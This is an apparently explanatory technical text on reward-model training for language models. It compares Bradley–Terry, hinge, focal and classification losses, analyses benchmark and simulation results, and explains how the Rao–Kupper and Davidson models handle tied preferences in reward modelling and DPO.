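The squared-margin and hinge losses both preserve the order of a single pair. If a share p of annotators prefers A to B, the squared-margin loss is lowest at a gap of m(2p − 1), which grows steadily with agreement. The hinge loss is lowest at a gap of m whenever p is above one half, so the gap is the same whether the majority is 51% or 99%.

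With three responses, the hinge loss can lose the order too. Suppose the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly, 60% of people prefer A to B, and 65% prefer B to C. It follows that 73.6% prefer A to C. If all three pairs are equally common and m = 1, the lowest average losses give these gaps:

| Pair | Share preferring the first | BT | Hinge | Squared margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 60% | 0.41 | 0 | 0.19 |
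| B and C | 65% | 0.62 | 1 | 0.29 |
| A and C | 73.6% | 1.02 | 1 | 0.48 |

Taken separately, each pair has its lowest hinge loss at a gap of 1, but the gap between A and C must equal the sum of the gaps between A and B and between B and C. The scores that minimize the total loss put A and B level, although 60% of people prefer A. More data wouldn't help, because these scores are already the optimum for unlimited data. So a loss that seems to target order more directly than Bradley–Terry can recover it less well. The hinge loss fails here because it discards the size of each majority.

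Liu and colleagues also tried variants that keep the sigmoid. Focal loss multiplies the BT loss by (1 − σ(d))^γ, which further reduces the weight of pairs the model already orders confidently. On a single pair, it preserves the order but shrinks the gap between the rewards. With γ = 2, the optimal prediction is only about 63% when 80% of annotators agree. A second version of focal loss also penalizes predictions close to a tie. The tempered-log loss replaces the logarithm with a power of σ(d), which limits the loss from any one mislabelled pair. Temperature scaling divides d by a constant T before applying the sigmoid.

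### Testing the losses against each other

Liu and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on about 80,000 preference pairs and compared the loss functions on RewardBench. The figures are percentages of test pairs in which the model scored the preferred response higher.

| Loss | Average | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 93.8 | 95.8 | 91.4 | 92.0 | 96.1 |
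| BT with temperature | 93.7 | 94.3 | 91.7 | 92.7 | 96.3 |
| Focal | 93.6 | 94.3 | 91.8 | 92.0 | 96.5 |
| Focal with penalty | 93.4 | 93.9 | 91.5 | 92.0 | 96.5 |
| Hinge | 93.3 | 94.1 | 90.2 | 92.6 | 96.3 |
| Tempered log | 92.9 | 96.4 | 87.4 | 91.8 | 96.2 |
| Squared margin | 92.3 | 90.2 | 89.0 | 93.3 | 96.7 |

An eighth loss, which classifies each response separately, scored 87.6. Liu and colleagues conclude that Bradley–Terry "consistently outperforms" the alternatives, but they report only one score per loss, with no error bars, which is too little evidence for that claim. Temperature scaling gives a rough check on the noise. Dividing the gap by T multiplies the ideal scores by T without changing their order, yet it moved the Chat score by 1.5 points. Bradley–Terry's half-point lead over the hinge loss could easily come from the details of training.

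The training data mattered at least as much as the loss function. RewardBench's maintainers warned Liu and colleagues that about 5,000 of their training prompts might overlap with the test. When Liu and colleagues removed the affected pairs and retrained the Bradley–Terry model, its average rose from 93.8 to 94.3. This gain was as large as the gap between the hinge loss and Bradley–Terry. Removing leaked test material normally lowers a score, but they suspect the removed pairs reflected different preferences from the benchmark's. The same base model scored only 88.1 when they trained it on an older dataset of 700,000 pairs.

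RewardBench checks only order, so it can't show whether a loss produces useful gaps for reinforcement learning. A high score on it also doesn't reliably carry over to other tests of order. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that the 27-billion-parameter model from 2024 averages 70.5 across seven benchmarks, including RewardBench. A newer model with 0.6 billion parameters scores 85.2 on RewardBench but averages 70.9 across the seven. The older model's lead of more than eight points on RewardBench disappears in the average, so a half-point lead on RewardBench is hard to interpret.

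A later comparison with smaller models has no consistent winner either. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) compares plain BT with two variants, one that adds a margin to the loss and one that uses label smoothing, which treats each label as slightly uncertain. The table gives the RewardBench averages.

| Base model | BT | BT with margin | BT with label smoothing |
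|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, first setting | 61.1 | 62.1 | 65.8 |
| Gemma 2B, second setting | 67.3 | 69.4 | 66.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B, first setting | 67.5 | 73.9 | 74.7 |
| Gemma 2 2B, second setting | 76.4 | 75.4 | 78.4 |

Plain BT comes last in two rows and second in the other two. Label smoothing is both the best and the worst choice for Gemma 2B, depending on the setting. The differences reach seven points, much larger than most in the Skywork comparison, perhaps because the choice of loss matters more when the base model is weaker. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) compared Bradley–Terry with regression on ratings and also found a much smaller difference on stronger models.

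Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, offer one explanation of why a loss with the right optimum can still train a poor ranker. In the final linear layer, the size of the update from one pair is exactly

(1 − σ(d)) × (distance between the two responses' hidden states).

Only the first factor measures how wrong the prediction is. If a model misorders two nearly identical solutions to a coding problem, with a gap of −1 and a distance of 1, the update has size 0.73. A pair that the model already orders correctly, with a gap of 1 but a distance of 10, produces an update of size 2.7, almost four times as large.

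For the rest of the network, Xie and colleagues derive an upper bound with the same two factors. They confirm by measurement that updates grow with distance among pairs with similar prediction errors. Reasoning pairs in RewardBench, which often differ by a single mistake, have the smallest distances and the weakest updates.

The proposed remedy, NormBT, divides each pair's loss by the distance between its two hidden states, then multiplies it by a running average of those distances to keep the overall update size about the same. If the Bradley–Terry model holds and the network is flexible enough, reweighting pairs leaves the ideal scores unchanged. NormBT raised accuracy on the Reasoning category by more than five points in some settings. Switching to a hinge or squared-margin loss wouldn't remove the distance factor, because it appears in the gradient of any loss that depends only on the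 gap between two scores.

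## Classifying each response as a winner or a loser

Seven of the eight losses that Liu and colleagues tested depend only on the difference between the scores of two paired responses. The eighth trains the reward model to predict whether each response won, looking at one response at a time. Sun and colleagues propose this approach as an alternative to Bradley–Terry. They argue that a reward model only has to rank responses, and they report that classification usually performs better than Bradley–Terry.

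### Splitting the pairs

The method has four steps:

1. Split each preference pair into two examples, each made up of the prompt and one response.
2. Label the chosen response 1 and the rejected response 0.
3. Train any binary classifier to predict the label from the prompt and the response.
4. To score a new response, take the classifier's probability p that the label is 1, and use the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), as the reward.

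In a neural network, the log-odds are the output just before the final sigmoid. Call this score s. With the usual cross-entropy loss, a pair contributes

−log σ(s_c) − log σ(−s_r),

where c is the chosen response and r the rejected one. Take a chosen response that scores 2.0 and a rejected one that scores 0.5. The BT loss is 0.201. The classification loss is 0.127 + 0.974 = 1.101, mostly because a score of 0.5 marks the rejected response as a probable winner. Lowering both scores by 1.25 leaves the BT loss where it was and cuts the classification loss to 0.774. So classification fixes the zero point that Bradley–Terry leaves free, and a score of zero means an even chance of winning.

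Sun and colleagues justify the method with a bound. If the classifier gets both responses right, the winner scores above zero and the loser below it, so the pair is in the right order. The share of misordered pairs therefore can't exceed the share of misclassified winners plus the share of misclassified losers. The paper prints the inequality with the probabilities of being right, but it should use the probabilities of being wrong. The bound can be loose. In the example above, the classifier wrongly labels the loser a winner but still orders the pair correctly.

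The two losses are more closely related than they look. Treat the classifier's two predictions as independent, and suppose that exactly one of the two responses won. The odds that it was the chosen one are exp(s_c − s_r), which is the Bradley–Terry formula. It follows that

classification loss = BT loss − log q,

where q = σ(s_c)σ(−s_r) + σ(−s_c)σ(s_r) is the classifier's probability that exactly one of the two won. In the example, q is 0.407 and −log q is 0.900, which accounts for the difference between 0.201 and 1.101. Swapping the two responses doesn't change q, so the extra term has nothing to do with which one the annotator chose. It pushes the two scores to opposite sides of zero, whichever way round they are.

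### What the log-odds measure

A Bradley–Terry model estimates the probability that one response beats another. A classifier never sees the opponent, so it estimates the probability that a response beats whatever opponent the data happened to give it. If the Bradley–Terry model is true and i's opponents j come at random from some pool, this probability is

P(i wins) = average over j of u_i / (u_i + u_j), with u = exp(r).

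Sun and colleagues relate this to the true reward with Jensen's inequality, which says that the average of a convex function is at least the function's value at the average. Since u_i/(u_i + u_j) is convex in u_j,

P(i wins) ≥ u_i / (u_i + E[u_j]).

The odds of winning are then at least u_i/E[u_j], and taking logs gives

s_i ≥ r_i − log E[exp(r_j)].

The last term is the same for every response as long as their opponents all come from the same pool. But a lower bound on each score doesn't guarantee that the scores rank responses in the same order as their rewards. For example, two responses with rewards of 0 and 3 could satisfy the bound with scores of 5 and 4, respectively.

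The scores keep the same order as the true rewards because raising r_i raises response i's chance of beating every opponent in the pool, and therefore its average chance of winning. Applying the Jensen argument to the probability of losing also gives an upper bound, s_i ≤ r_i + log E[exp(−r_j)], so the score stays within a fixed band around the true reward. The table shows the log-odds when half the opponents have a reward of −1 and half have a reward of 1, and when the two rewards are −3 and 3 instead.

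| True reward | Log-odds, opponents at ±1 | Log-odds, opponents at ±3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 1.67 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 3.58 | 1.86 |

The order is right in both columns, but the gaps shrink, most of all when the opponents vary a lot. Gaps can also grow. If A and B are compared only with each other and 80% of annotators prefer A, their log-odds are log 4 and −log 4, so the gap is 2.77, twice the Bradley–Terry gap. These changes don't affect best-of-n sampling, but they do affect reinforcement learning, where the sizes of the gaps matter.

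When both responses in each pair answer the same prompt, the pool of opponents also changes from prompt to prompt. A typical answer to a prompt wins about half its comparisons and gets a score near zero, whether answers to that prompt are usually excellent or usually poor. The classifier therefore has to learn what a typical answer to each prompt looks like. Bradley–Terry training doesn't require this, because any part of the score that the two responses share cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.

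### When win rates give the same order

Suppose annotators compare every pair among N responses m times, and response i wins w_i of its comparisons. Give each response its own score and minimise the total BT loss. In the slope with respect to r_i, each comparison with j that i wins contributes σ(r_i − r_j) − 1, and each one it loses contributes σ(r_i − r_j). At the minimum, the slope is zero:

m Σ_{j≠i} σ(r_i − r_j) = w_i.

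The fitted model thus predicts exactly as many wins for each response as it actually had. Now add m/2 to both sides, which amounts to letting each response play m matches against itself and win half of them. The left side becomes

F(r_i) = m Σ_j σ(r_i − r_j),

where the sum now runs over all N responses. F is the same function for every response, and it always increases. So if i won more often than k, its Bradley–Terry score must be higher, and the reverse also holds.

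The proof holds even if people's choices don't fit the Bradley–Terry model. When every response is compared with the same others equally often, win rates and Bradley–Terry scores give the same ranking, even if preferences are cyclic. Real datasets come close to this on average when developers draw both responses at random from one policy, because each response is then compared with one from the same distribution. A single response may have been compared with only one other, but a classifier pools the results of responses with similar features.

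When winners and losers come independently from two separate distributions, as in Pukdee and colleagues' analysis, a classifier trained on equal numbers of each has the same optimum as Bradley–Terry, so the two objectives agree on the gaps between scores as well as their order. In principle, developers who take every winner from a strong model and every loser from a weak one therefore lose nothing by splitting the pairs and classifying each response separately.

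### When they disagree

Suppose four responses have true rewards S = 3, A = 2, B = 1 and W = −1, and annotators' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Developers collect equal numbers of labels for three pairs: S–A, B–W and S–W. S beats A 73.1% of the time, B beats W 88.1%, and S beats W 98.2%.

| Response | True reward | Win rate | Log-odds | BT score, with W set to −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
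| S | 3 | 85.7% | 1.79 | 3 |
| A | 2 | 26.9% | −1.00 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 88.1% | 2.00 | 1 |
| W | −1 | 6.9% | −2.61 | −1 |

B has the highest win rate because annotators compared it only with W, the weakest response, and A has a low win rate because they compared it only with S, the strongest. A classifier with unlimited data would therefore rank B first, and best-of-4 sampling would pick B, with a reward of 1, over S, with a reward of 3. Bradley–Terry training recovers the true rewards because the comparisons of S with both A and W connect the four responses. If annotators compared all six pairs equally often, the win rates would be 86.5% for S, 65.1% for A, 42.3% for B and 6.2% for W, which matches the order of their rewards.

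Comparing only responses of similar quality makes the classifier's task harder. If eleven responses have rewards 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 10, and each is compared only with its neighbours, every response from 1 to 9 loses to the one above as often as it beats the one below. All nine therefore have a win rate of exactly 50%, and a classifier can't tell them apart. Bradley–Terry scores still recover all eleven rewards, given enough labels. Sun and colleagues' proof that Bradley–Terry training converges favours pairs that are close in reward. A developer who followed that advice strictly and then trained a classifier would have removed most of the differences in win rate that the classifier needs.

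A project that collects new pairs with every generation of its model faces a milder version of this risk. Later responses are better, but so are the responses they are compared with, so a losing response from the latest generation may be better than a winning one from the first. The Bradley–Terry objective also needs a link between generations, through direct comparisons or shared features. If annotators never compared S with W in the example, the data would not determine the scores of S and A relative to those of B and W.

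### The 12,000-run comparison

Sun and colleagues tested the two objectives in a simulation with six language models: Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B, LLaMA 3 8B, and a version of each that they fine-tuned on demonstrations written by GPT-4. The prompts came from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets, which each had about 42,000 training prompts and 2,300 test prompts. Each language model wrote ten responses to every training prompt and 500 to every test prompt.

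Open-source reward models replaced annotators. If the true rewards of two responses differed by g, the simulated annotator picked the better one with probability σ(βg), so a larger β meant fewer mistakes. The researchers used six values of β, which gave labeling error rates between 5% and 38%, and four dataset sizes from 5,000 to 40,000 labels.

Small models, rather than the language models themselves, served as the reward models. Gemma 2B turned each prompt and response into a fixed list of numbers, called an embedding, which the small models learned to score. There were three of these models: a three-layer network trained with the BT loss, the same network trained as a classifier, and a classifier built with LightGBM, a program that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. According to *Reusing Embeddings* (2025), a position paper in favour of this approach, training on 10,000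 samples and evaluating on 4,000 takes LightGBM 8 seconds on an ordinary processor and a three-layer network 28 seconds.

Three ways of choosing pairs and five random seeds bring the total to 12,960 runs, but they all use only two sets of prompts, one embedding model and a few simulated annotators. In the full version of the paper, Sun and colleagues add two more datasets, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, and again find that classifiers generally do better, although they reuse the simulated annotator from their helpfulness experiments.

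The test was best-of-500 sampling, with the simulated annotator's own reward model scoring each pick. In the main comparison, both kinds of classifier generally improved on the language model's average response by more than the Bradley–Terry network did. The result depended on the noise:

| β | Wrong labels, Harmless | Wrong labels, Helpful | Which did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37% | 38% | Classifiers, in general |
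| 0.7 | 33% | 34% | Classifiers, in general |
| 1 | 28% | 30% | Classifiers, in general |
| 3 | 14% | 14% | Bradley–Terry, or about equal |
| 5 | 9% | 9% | Bradley–Terry, or about equal |
| 10 | 5% | 5% | Bradley–Terry, or about equal |

Sun and colleagues summarise this as an advantage for Bradley–Terry when fewer than 10% of labels are wrong. They also report that classifiers did better at every dataset size from 5,000 to 40,000 labels and improved more steadily as labels were added. But the main results on dataset size all used β = 1, which was also the default elsewhere. In those experiments 28–30% of labels were wrong, and classifiers were already ahead at that noise level.

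If the InstructGPT labellers erred independently, their agreement rate implies that at least 16% of their labels were wrong. In the table, Bradley–Terry did as well as classifiers or better at a 14% error rate, while classifiers led at 28%. If the labellers' true error rate is close to 16%, these results give little reason to switch to classifiers.

Sun, Shen and Ton describe the main result more cautiously on their project page than in their paper. On the page, they say that classifiers are "comparable" to Bradley–Terry models in most experiments, but work with any classification software and hold up better when labels are poor or few. The page appears to predate the paper's release. ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, chose the paper for an oral presentation in 2025, which reflects its reviewers' interest but does not replace a replication.

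### Why the classifiers did better

Wrong assumptions about annotators can't explain why the Bradley–Terry (BT) network did worse than the classifiers in this experiment. A simulated annotator who picks the better response with probability σ(βg) follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly, with βr as the true reward. This holds at every noise level, including those at which the BT network fell furthest behind. The design also favored the classifiers. In the main runs, both responses in a pair were drawn at random from the same language model, so neither of the failures in the previous examples could occur.

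Sun and colleagues suggest that the classifier has an easier target. By the law of total variance,

Var(P(i beats j)) = Var(P(i wins)) + E_i[Var_j(P(i beats j))].

The first term on the right is the variance of the classifier's target, and the second can't be negative. The classifier's target therefore varies less, and they conclude it is easier to learn.

This argument leaves out the noise in the labels. Half of all labels are 1 and half are 0, so their total variance is 0.25 under either objective, and the part the target doesn't account for is noise. With the four responses S, A, B and W and all six pairs equally common, the Bradley–Terry target has a variance of 0.139, which leaves 0.111 as noise. The classifier's target has a variance of 0.088, which leaves 0.162 as noise. The classifier's target varies less because it doesn't depend on the opponent, and the label is harder to predict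 without knowing the opponent. The classifier's function is also no simpler to learn, since both networks map one embedding to one number.

The extra term −log q offers another possible explanation. It depends only on which responses were paired, so wrong labels don't affect it, and it may steady training when the labels are poor. Researchers could test this by training with

BT loss − λ log q

and varying λ. Setting λ to 0 gives Bradley–Terry and setting it to 1 gives classification, so the runs would show whether the term helps and how much of it is best.

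Training settings may explain the result just as well. Both networks used a learning rate of 0.001, layers of the same size, at most 30 passes over the data, and the same early-stopping rule. Sun and colleagues kept these fixed to isolate the effect of the objective, and they say that tuning would very likely improve performance. But the same settings may not suit both losses equally well. Noisy labels make overfitting more likely, so network size and stopping point matter most in the runs where the BT network did badly. The gap might shrink or disappear if each objective were tuned separately.

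The comparison with LightGBM does not separate the effect of using trees from the effect of changing the objective. A Bradley–Terry version of LightGBM would have done so. Tree-based programs can minimise a pairwise loss because they need only its slope with respect to each score, and search engines have long ranked results this way. Sun and colleagues, however, treat the neural network as the only workable choice for Bradley–Terry, because the loss needs two copies of the same model, one for each response.

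Liu and colleagues found the opposite with a full-sized reward model. In their single run of each loss, classification scored 6.2 points below Bradley–Terry on RewardBench, about four times the next largest gap. However, their pairs were not drawn at random from a single policy. A dataset assembled from several sources can easily pair some responses with strong opponents and others with weak ones, which makes win rates misleading. The frozen embeddings are another difference, because training a reward model usually also changes the language model that processes the responses.

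### Comparing responses to different prompts

A classifier labels each response separately, so the winner and the loser don't need to have answered the same prompt. The Bradley–Terry formula doesn't require this either. Sun and colleagues compare the usual practice of pairing only responses to the same prompt to ranking young footballers in different cities who play only within their own city. Without matches between cities, nobody knows how a player from one city would do in another.

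Comparisons across prompts can also produce more accurate labels. Sun and colleagues prove this for rewards that follow a symmetric distribution with a single peak, provided that annotators' accuracy rises with the reward gap and levels off. If average rewards vary as much between prompts as individual rewards do within a prompt, pairing responses at random across prompts doubles the variance of the reward gap. In the noisiest of their Gaussian examples, this raises the share of correct labels from 67.5% to 72.5%.

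But accurate labels aren't always informative. If some prompts had far better answers than others, almost every cross-prompt label would be correct, but the labels would mostly reflect which prompt was easier. They would be little help in picking the best of 500 answers to one prompt.

In the simulation, with 40,000 labels and β at 1, cross-prompt training nevertheless beat same-prompt training on both datasets, across the six language models and three kinds of reward model. To find out why, Sun and colleagues scored ten responses to each prompt and built two artificial datasets, one from the two middle-ranked responses to each prompt and the other from the best and the worst. With the middle-ranked pairs, same-prompt training often produced reward models that failed to improve on the language model, and cross-prompt comparisons helped a great deal. With the best and worst responses, cross-prompt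 comparisons made less difference but did no obvious harm.

Randomly chosen pairs had reward gaps about as small as those of the middle-ranked pairs. This suggests that when annotators compare two random responses from the same model, many of their labels are close to guesses. Developers can address this by comparing responses across prompts or by choosing more varied responses to the same prompt, although picking the best and worst responses requires already having a reward model.

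Human annotators might not get the same benefit. A simulated annotator has a score for every response, so it can compare a recipe with a poem as easily as it compares two recipes, but a person has to decide what it means for the recipe to be more helpful than the poem. If the simulated annotator's reward model was trained on same-prompt pairs with the BT loss, as most are, that training did not fix the relative scores of answers to different prompts, and some of the cross-prompt labels would reflect arbitrary offsets.

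Cross-prompt pairing also gives a classifier's scores the same zero point for every prompt, because every response's opponents now come from the same pool. A score of 1 therefore means the same log-odds of winning whatever the prompt.

### Labels that never came in pairs

Splitting pairs discards information, but some feedback doesn't come in pairs, such as a thumbs up from a user who has seen only one response. Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), a 2024 method that Sun and colleagues discuss as related work, learns from such feedback. It draws on a theory from behavioural economics in which people weigh losses and gains differently, and it trains the policy directly, without a separate reward model.

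*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes a production system that uses both objectives. Meta built it to make the language models behind AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger more engaging. The team trained 70-billion-parameter reward models with the Bradley–Terry loss on annotators' comparisons of paired responses. It also trained binary classifiers, mostly with 8 billion parameters, on signals from ordinary users. Each classifier predicted whether a user would do one particular thing, such as continue the conversation within ten minutes, react with a heart or a thumb, or write feedback.

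These classifiers don't depend on the strength of an opponent, but their labels have other weaknesses. People may keep chatting because they like the character or have time to spare, and only some press a button. Nie and colleagues found that user signals stayed noisy despite extensive filtering, so they kept the Bradley–Terry preference model as the main reward. Of the signals they tried, they kept only two, whether the user continued the conversation and whether the user gave a thumbs up. They used these only to help select responses for fine-tuning data, and they consider it an open question how to use such signals well in reinforcement learning.

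## Modelling ties with the Rao–Kupper and Davidson models

Every comparison so far has had a winner, but people often find two responses equally good. In one example from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, a user asks for help setting up a running routine. One response asks what kind of running the user is interested in, and the other asks what kind of program they want. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024) use this pair in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* to argue that annotators need the option to mark a tie. Ten reward models trained on the data scored the two responses only 0.0027 apart on average.

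A tie means that the annotator prefers neither response. The Bradley–Terry model can't represent ties, because the probabilities that each response wins add up to 1 even when the responses are equally good. P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper added ties to the model in 1967, as did Roger Davidson in 1970, but most reward-modelling projects get rid of ties instead.

### Forbidding, dropping or splitting ties

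Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) note in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* that annotation guidelines typically forbid ties explicitly, so an annotator who sees no difference has to guess.

Other projects drop pairs whose responses are too close in quality. According to Chen and colleagues, Meta applied DPO to Llama 3 using only pairs in which the chosen response was better or significantly better, and discarded pairs of similar responses. For Qwen2, Alibaba sampled several responses to each prompt and kept the ones its reward model scored highest and lowest.

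A third option is to count a tie as half a win for each side. *TasteRoute* (2026), a paper on choosing a video generator to suit a user's taste, does this when it fits a Bradley–Terry model to the outcome (win, loss or tie) that most annotators chose for each pair of videos. It uses the fitted probabilities for training but scores its results with a separate measure that needs no fitted model.

With half-wins, a tied pair contributes

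½[−log σ(d)] + ½[−log σ(−d)]

to the loss. This is lowest when the gap d is zero. At a gap of 1 the slope is 0.231, which pulls the two scores back together. If annotators who must choose between equals flip a fair coin, forced choices give the same loss on average, so forbidding ties and splitting them lead to the same reward model when data is unlimited. With limited data, the coin flips add noise.

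Dropping ties and splitting them evenly produce different reward gaps. Suppose 50% of annotators prefer A, 20% prefer B and 30% call it a tie. Dropping the ties leaves A with 5 of every 7 wins, and the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest at a gap of log 2.5, or about 0.92. Splitting the ties gives A 65% of the wins, and the loss is lowest at about 0.62. Which gap is more accurate depends on why annotators declare ties.

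### Rao and Kupper's threshold

Rao and Kupper assumed that people can't detect small differences. As in the Bradley–Terry model, the annotator perceives the true gap d plus a logistic error. But the annotator now chooses A only if the perceived difference is above a threshold α, chooses B only if it is below −α, and declares a tie in between. The probabilities follow directly from the logistic distribution:

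P(A wins) = σ(d − α)

P(B wins) = σ(−d − α)

P(tie) = 1 − σ(d − α) − σ(−d − α).

Writing ν for exp(α), and a and b for the strengths exp(r_A) and exp(r_B), turns these into

P(A wins) = a / (a + νb)

P(B wins) = b / (νa + b)

P(tie) = (ν² − 1)ab / [(a + νb)(νa + b)].

At ν = 1 the threshold is zero and the model is Bradley–Terry. Equally good responses tie with probability (ν − 1)/(ν + 1), which is one third at ν = 2 and two thirds at ν = 5.

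For a pair with a winner, the training loss is the BT loss with α subtracted from the score gap, so the model has to separate the two responses by a wider margin to reach the same loss. For a tied pair, the slope of the loss with respect to the gap is P(A wins) − P(B wins). This is zero when the scores are equal; otherwise, training moves them closer together.

### Davidson's geometric mean

Under Bradley–Terry, the odds of A beating B are a to b. Rao and Kupper's threshold breaks this rule even for comparisons that produce a winner. Davidson kept the rule and added a second one, that the probability of a tie is proportional to the geometric mean of the two probabilities of winning:

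P(A wins) / P(B wins) = a/b

P(tie) = ν √[P(A wins) × P(B wins)].

By the first rule, the two winning probabilities are ka and kb for some number k. The second then makes the probability of a tie νk√(ab). All three have to add up to 1, so k = 1 / (a + b + ν√(ab)), which gives

P(A wins) = a / (a + b + ν√(ab))

P(tie) = ν√(ab) / (a + b + ν√(ab)).

The tie term is largest relative to a + b when the strengths are equal, so ties are most likely in close matches. Setting ν to 0 gives the Bradley–Terry model.

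Papers define Davidson's ν differently. Chen and colleagues write the tie term as 2ν√(ab), so their ν = 1 corresponds to ν = 2 in the formulas above. Tran, Phung and Venkatesh (2018) omit the 2 in *Probabilistic Models over Ordered Partitions with Application in Learning to Rank*. In the formulas above, all three outcomes are equally likely at a gap of zero when ν is 2 for Rao–Kupper or 1 for Davidson.

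| True gap d | Rao–Kupper: win, tie, loss | Davidson: win, tie, loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.576, 0.269, 0.155 | 0.506, 0.307, 0.186 |
| 2 | 0.787, 0.150, 0.063 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 |
| 4 | 0.965, 0.026, 0.009 | 0.867, 0.117, 0.016 |

The models differ most when one response is much better. At a gap of 4, Rao–Kupper predicts ties in 2.6% of comparisons, while Davidson predicts them in 11.7%. Developers with many labels per pair could check which model better matches annotators' behavior by computing P(tie)² / [P(A wins) × P(B wins)]. This ratio is the same for every pair under Davidson but falls as the gap grows under Rao–Kupper.

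Davidson's formula also shows what splitting ties assumes. The loss on a tied pair is

log(exp(d/2) + exp(−d/2) + ν) − log ν.

For a fixed ν, the last term doesn't affect the scores. As ν approaches zero, the first term approaches the half-win loss. A developer who splits ties into half-wins is therefore fitting Davidson's model as if ties almost never happened, and the fit gets worse as ties become more common.

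The theory behind Bradley–Terry training also covers the Rao–Kupper and Davidson models. Luo and colleagues list both among the comparison models that satisfy their conditions for a bound on regret. One condition is that the log-probability of each outcome is a concave function of the reward gap, so the loss on a pair, as a function of that gap, has no local minima that aren't global.

### How the shortcuts change the gap

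Developers who drop or split ties and then train with the BT loss will, given unlimited data on a single pair, learn these gaps:

| True gap | Rao–Kupper, ties dropped | Rao–Kupper, ties split | Davidson, ties dropped | Davidson, ties split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.31 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 2.52 | 1.83 | 2.00 | 1.31 |
| 4 | 4.67 | 3.78 | 4.00 | 2.52 |

If Davidson's model is true, dropping ties wastes data but doesn't distort the estimated gaps, because the odds among the remaining labels are still a to b. With ν known to be 1, a developer who drops ties needs about 8% more comparisons than one who keeps them to estimate a gap of 1 with the same precision, and about 34% more for a gap of 2.

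If the Rao–Kupper model is true, dropping ties inflates the learned gap. At a true gap of 1, A wins 0.576/0.155 = 3.71 times as often as B, so the learned gap is log 3.71 = 1.31. The learned gap always has the right sign, so the better response of each pair still scores higher. But small gaps grow by a third and a gap of 4 grows by only a sixth, so adjusting the KL penalty β can't correct them all.

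Uneven inflation can reverse the order of two responses that annotators never compared directly. Suppose X is 4 better than a baseline Z, and annotators link the two through a chain of four comparisons, each with a gap of 1. Y is 4.5 better than Z, and annotators compare Y with Z directly. If each response has its own score, dropping the ties puts X 5.24 above Z and Y only 5.18 above Z, so X ranks above Y even though Y is better.

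Splitting ties shrinks the gap under both models. Liu, Ge and Zhu derive the error for Rao–Kupper, assuming that annotators choose at random when they see no difference:

learned gap = d + log{[2ν + (1 + ν²)exp(−d)] / [1 + ν² + 2ν exp(−d)]}.

If ties are counted as half-wins, the error in the learned gap under the Rao–Kupper model never exceeds log[(1 + ν²)/(2ν)], which is 0.22 at ν = 2 and 0.96 at ν = 5. Under Davidson's model, the error has no upper limit. Ties between very unequal responses are much more common than upsets in that model, so most of the weaker response's score comes from half-wins. For large gaps, the learned gap therefore grows only half as fast as the true one.

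Dropping ties has another drawback when each pair has few labels. If nine annotators choose A and one declares a tie, dropping the tie makes the pair unanimous, and the BT loss has no finite optimum. Keeping the tie makes the optimal reward gap finite, because the tie is evidence against an arbitrarily large gap. The gap is 2.94 if the tie counts as half a win for each response, 2.92 with Rao–Kupper at ν = 2, and 4.75 with Davidson at ν = 1.

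In the earlier example, where 50% preferred A, 20% preferred B and 30% saw a tie, both models fit the labels exactly, Rao–Kupper with a gap of 0.69 and Davidson with a gap of 0.92. One pair can't show which model is right, because each has two adjustable numbers, d and ν, and only two of the three shares are independent. Telling the models apart requires data from pairs with different gaps.

### Adding ties to direct preference optimisation

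Chen and colleagues put both tie models into DPO, where the reward is implicit in the policy and the gap between two responses is

d = β log[π(A)/π₀(A)] − β log[π(B)/π₀(B)],

where π₀ is again the starting policy. The researchers replaced the Bradley–Terry probability of this gap with the Rao–Kupper or Davidson probability of the recorded outcome. They set ν so that equally good responses would tie half the time, which means ν = 3 for Rao–Kupper and 2 for Davidson.

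They had no ties from human annotators, so they constructed them. For translation from Chinese and French into English, they used a model with 7 billion parameters to generate 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with an automatic metric called BLEURT. The best and worst translations formed a clear preference pair, and the two different translations with the closest scores formed a tied pair. This gave about 16,000 pairs of each kind for Chinese and 800 for French. For summaries of Reddit posts, they first trained a model with ordinary DPO on all the pairs, then treated the pair with the smallest gap in implicit reward for each post as a tie. This gave about 14,000 ties, 15.3% of the data.

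Ordinary DPO did worse on all three tasks when the researchers added the tied pairs, with the slightly better response in each marked as the winner. When they added the same pairs using Rao–Kupper or Davidson, performance was similar to that of ordinary DPO on clear pairs alone, and the policy stayed closer to its starting point. Training on a tie pushes the policy to keep the relative probability of the two responses where it was, which limits how far the policy moves.

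The difference is larger for the gaps on Chinese translations that the models had not trained on. The table gives results for β = 0.1. The first three rows use the Rao–Kupper probabilities to sort pairs into clear and tied, and the last row uses Davidson's.

| Training | Clear pairs recognised | Tied pairs recognised | Gap on clear pairs (mean ± s.d.) | Gap on tied pairs (mean ± s.d.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
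| DPO, clear pairs only | 87.1% | 33.1% | 8.2 ± 12.0 | 0.7 ± 13.2 |
| DPO, clear and tied pairs | 72.0% | 62.1% | 2.4 ± 3.3 | 0.4 ± 4.8 |
| Rao–Kupper, clear and tied pairs | 74.5% | 71.7% | 2.9 ± 4.3 | 0.0 ± 1.3 |
| Davidson, clear and tied pairs | 79.6% | 67.9% | 4.6 ± 5.8 | 0.0 ± 2.0 |

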